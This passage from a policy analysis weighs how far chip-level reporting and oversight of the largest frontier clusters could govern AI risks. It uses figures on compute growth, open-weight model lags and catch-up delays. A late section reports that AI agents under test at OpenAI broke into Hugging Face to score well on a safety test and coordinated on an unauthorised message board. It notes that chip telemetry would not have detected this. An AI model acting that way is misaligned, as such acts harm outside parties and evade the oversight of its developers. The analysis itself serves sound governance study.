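Current growth is slightly faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter was doubling about every nine months, and in November that total capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which is close to the same rate. With a nine-month doubling time and a mandate on every new chip, coverage would rise like this:

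| Time since the mandate began | Older chips as a share of capacity | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 50% | 50% |
| 18 months | 25% | 75% |
| 30 months | 10% | 90% |
| 36 months | 6% | 94% |

These figures depend on continued growth. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If the doubling time rose to 18 months, older chips would still make up 31% of capacity after 30 months.

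A mandate on exports alone would cover far less. If 72% of new capacity keeps going to the United States, a rule like the Chip Security Act could cover at most 28% of new capacity, and only about 25% of all capacity after thirty months. The actual share would be lower because that 28% includes chips that China makes for itself.

Rising coverage also exaggerates growth, as it does in Epoch AI's database. Between the ninth and eighteenth months in the table, total capacity doubles, but the capacity of reporting chips triples. Dividing by coverage fixes this if old and new chips do similar work, but developers often use their newest chips for their largest training runs.

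The amount of ungoverned hardware can hold steady or grow even as its share of the total falls. If a mandate began with 20 million H100-equivalents in the world, there would be about 200 million thirty months later, and the original 20 million could still be running without reporting anything. If smugglers also took 3% of the new chips and kept them from reporting, they would add more than 5 million H100-equivalents, about eight times Epoch AI's median estimate for everything smuggled to China through 2025.

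## Whether it is enough to govern the largest frontier clusters

A regulator could tolerate millions of unreported chips if nothing very dangerous could run on them. A common reply to the selection problem is therefore to govern the few largest frontier clusters, where the most capable models come from, and worry much less about the rest.

### The case for watching the largest clusters

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, or 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). A rule that applied to these five companies would therefore cover most of the world's capacity.

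New capabilities should also appear first where there is the most computing power. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). As training costs fall, more people can afford any given capability, which the paper calls the access effect. Any given budget also buys a better model, which it calls the performance effect, and this helps the biggest spenders too.

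Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train this year, and the cost falls tenfold every year. A company that can spend $100 million can afford it in one year, a laboratory with $10 million in two, and a small group with $1 million in three. After three years, the company's $100 million buys training that would have cost $100 billion at the start, so the company is still as far ahead of the small group as it ever was, even though the small group can now match an old model.

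The largest developers' lead gives everyone else time to prepare. If these developers have to test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results, a government learns of a new danger before it spreads. It could then, for example, tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, or have the developers use their models to find software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest users helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

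Selection effects also do little harm among clusters this large. Suppose the world has 40 clusters of at least 100,000 H100-equivalents. They are hard to hide, so satellite images and purchase records should produce a nearly complete list. If 38 of them report, inspectors can visit the other two, and nobody has to estimate from a sample. But the reports and inspections cover only those 40 clusters, which is enough for the regulator only if the risky work needs a cluster of that size.

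### What a rule for the largest clusters would miss

Much of the world's AI computing happens outside the leading labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working capacity at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most computing together probably used less than half. Epoch AI's September medians for the five imply a combined share of 38% if new chips take three months to enter service, and 51% if they take six. With a three-month delay, about 10 million H100-equivalents, as much capacity as a thousand clusters of 10,000 H100s, were doing other work, such as recommending videos or running smaller companies' models.

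The labs' share may rise quickly. In one illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's capacity and quadruple their own capacity every year while the world's total triples. After five years they have about 80%, but the capacity outside those two companies has also grown, by roughly fiftyfold. The illustration is not a forecast, because such growth would need an economic transformation, but it shows that the labs' share can grow without reducing the hardware available to everyone else.

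Governing the clusters also doesn't identify who uses them, as with the chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of its competitor xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Someone who wants a capable model may not need to train one at all. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the finished model, and anyone can download them, adapt the model and run it on their own machines. Users can also remove the safeguards, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Estimates of how far these models trail the best closed ones depend on the test:

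| Measure | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General capability since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months on average |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*) | 6–7 months |
| Cyber skills, UK government's AI institute, August 2026 (Semafor) | 4–7 months |
| Public tests (*How far behind are open models*) | 4–6 months |
| Private tests (same analysis) | 8–10 months |

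The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, but even on those, the lag is less than a year. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, including Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which leads the October comparison, so the table also roughly shows how far behind Chinese developers are. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a gaming card match the frontier's performance within a year, at which point running a model that capable no longer requires a cluster.

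Governments can also get around a rule on American companies by building large clusters from their own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is less than 4% of Nvidia's output, and a shortage of high-bandwidth memory will probably limit Huawei's production for years. If Huawei has only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

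These percentages matter for a race between countries, but much less for a single project. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a working data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents of Huawei chips, which should reach 141,000 by early 2028. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, it has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It is still eight times the size of a 10,000-chip cluster. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible.

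### How long a smaller cluster takes to catch up

Suppose somebody has 10,000 H100s that do not report. Each can do at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that developers have commonly used for training. A real run might achieve 40% of that, so in 180 days the cluster could do about 6 × 10^25 operations. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26, or eight times as many. If better methods cut the requirement to a third every year, the smaller cluster could match that run after about 1.9 years. The general formula is

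delay in years = ln(F/H) / ln(g)

where F is the number of operations in the frontier run, H is the number the smaller cluster can do in one run, g is the factor by which the requirement falls each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. Here that is ln(8.3)/ln(3), or 2.12/1.10. The delay ends when the smaller cluster can start, and its run then takes another six months.

The threefold rate matches the estimate in *The Price of Progress* (2025), but that estimate is based on the falling price of running models rather than the cost of training them. For training, the best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 16-fold or 60-fold from the same data, depending on the averaging method, and its author expects about 20-fold over the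 next year.

F is just as uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that growth continued after Grok 4, a run in December 2026 would take about 5 × 10^27 operations. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released a month after Grok 4, took only about 6.6 × 10^25. GPT-5 still scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Epoch AI marks its compute estimates for both models as speculative.

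The table gives the delay in months for the cluster of 10,000 H100s:

| Frontier run to match | Operations | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 2 | 1 | under 1 | under 1 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 37 | 23 | 11 | 7 |
| Trend for December 2026 | 5 × 10^27 | 77 | 48 | 23 | 14 |

At a threefold rate, the delay could be one month or four years, depending on which run the cluster has to match. A policy that counts on 1.9 years of warning therefore depends on a guess about which run that will be. With a tenth as many chips, the delay is 2.1 years longer at a threefold rate and one year longer at a tenfold rate. At the other extreme, Horinger could in theory do about 5 × 10^26 operations in 180 days, enough for another Grok 4 with no delay. In practice it would probably need longer, because Huawei's less mature software wastes more of the chips' theoretical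 speed.

One recent model caught up faster than most of these figures suggest. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, less than seven months after Grok 4. It scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index to Grok 4's 147.4, a difference well within the margin of error. Its training took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about 1/86 of Grok 4's total. Fewer than 1,000 H100s could complete that training in 180 days, and a cluster that small would be very hard to find from outside. The run also falls below the 10^25 operations at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) criticises that threshold for staying fixed while the field advances.

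Kimi K2.5 is an imperfect test of the formula. GPT-5's score suggests that Grok 4 used far more computing than it needed, and equal test scores do not guarantee equal ability in real use. The estimate also leaves out experiments and failed runs, which, according to Epoch AI, took up more of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 than final training runs did. A secret project would need spare capacity for experiments and failed runs, or would have to copy methods others had already worked out.

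A smaller developer can also save computing by training on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 3% of the computing. If smaller developers rely on distillation, their progress depends on the frontier developers' work, and a pause at the frontier would slow them too.

One good reason to expect longer delays is that a small cluster may gain less from new methods than the frontier does. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the measured savings come from methods that help more as runs get larger. In its experiments, replacing an older design with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10^16. But the experiments stopped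 at around 10^18 operations, and a 10,000-chip run is tens of millions of times larger. Such a run would use nearly three times as much computing as the original GPT-4, so it may be large enough to get most of the benefit.

If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year and the smaller cluster never expands, each year's new frontier model takes longer to match than the last, by about a year and a half at a threefold rate and eight months at a tenfold rate. This is the performance effect again, and it supports the case for watching the leaders. The effect offers less protection against a danger with a fixed threshold. If a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a biological weapon, the smaller cluster only has to reach that level, however far ahead the leaders are by then.

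Some dangerous models may not need a large cluster. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, which one H100 could do in three days. They warn that specialised biological models like it could help with weapons, even though most dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in large general-purpose models.

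A regulator can respond to falling computing requirements by monitoring smaller clusters. If requirements fall threefold a year, a rule that began with clusters of 100,000 H100s would have to reach clusters of 10,000 after about two years to keep covering the same capability. If they fall tenfold a year, it would have to do so after one year. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that if this continues, limits based on computing will eventually become infeasible, for example once a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. New hardware features may come too late to help. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, a total of five and a half to eight years. Only one of the 12 delays in the table is longer than five and a half years.

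All of this applies to people who train their own models. Someone who only wants to use a capability can wait until a training run is cheap enough or a good enough open-weight model is released, whichever comes first. Going by how far open-weight models currently lag the frontier, such a model will often be released within ten months.

### When the danger is on the governed chips

Most of the argument about selection assumes that somebody plans a risky workload and looks for a place to hide it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on its own systems broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research spent six days on OpenAI's premises to find out why (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents had been trying to do well on an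 internal safety test, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board.

If OpenAI's chips had been reporting to a regulator, the reports would probably have looked normal. The chips would have been where they belonged, with valid licences. A workload detector would have correctly labelled the work as inference, and OpenAI could have truthfully declared the job as a safety test.

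The messages would not have stood out in the traffic readings either. If they averaged 2,000 characters, all 70,000 would total about 140 megabytes, a trivial amount for a large cluster's network. Somebody had to see what the agents were writing or which outside systems they were contacting to notice the problem. A developer can record this information, but power and memory readings don't include it.

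Nobody at OpenAI had planned a break-in, so nobody had to decide whether hiding this workload was worth the price of ungoverned hardware. Risks of this kind arise wherever capable models run, so better monitoring does not move them to ungoverned chips. The most capable models run mainly on frontier clusters, which is a strong argument for governing those clusters. Chip readings alone would not be enough, and governance should also include containment rules, access to records and the power to stop a job. Pilz and colleagues make the related point that control over large clusters would let a government act quickly when a deployed model causes harm. That response would still depend on someone noticing the harm.

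### What frontier telemetry would reveal about each threat

How much a regulator would learn depends on the threat. The table covers a hypothetical case in which every frontier cluster outside secret state projects sends accurate reports of location, licence status and workload, and smaller clusters send nothing.

| Threat | Where the work would probably run | What the reports would reveal |
|---|---|---|
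| Frontier training by a known company | The largest clusters | Where, when and roughly how much the company trained, but not what the model can do |
| Later replication | Clusters of perhaps 1,000 to 100,000 H100s | Almost nothing, though reports of the first run show roughly when the delay began |
| Misuse of existing models | A developer's servers, rented chips or a gaming card | On a developer's servers, inference with no sign of its purpose; elsewhere, nothing |
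| Covert state projects | Domestic or smuggled chips | Nothing directly |
| Unplanned behaviour by a developer's own models | Mostly the largest clusters | That the models were running |

Frontier training is the only threat for which the reports would give a regulator most of what it needs to begin an inquiry. Even for frontier training, the regulator would need the company's declarations to tell which of a cluster's many experiments led to a new model, and test results to know whether that model was dangerous.

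Misuse can take far too little computing to notice. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack. Even if all of that money went on chips at $3 an hour each, it would rent eight of them for less than two days. Harmless jobs of that size are far too numerous for any inspectorate to check. Faster updates would help more than better telemetry, because the attacks work only until users install the fix.

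Useful evidence about covert state projects comes from sources other than the chips' own reports. Epoch AI estimated Horinger's capacity without such reports, but satellite images and company statements reveal much less about a site's purpose. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at another site in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Each chip has about half the power of an H100, so the installation would be about as large as Horinger. The people who described the plan say that the chips are for serving users and that DeepSeek currently has no plans to train models on them. Satellite images would not show whether DeepSeek later switched to training.
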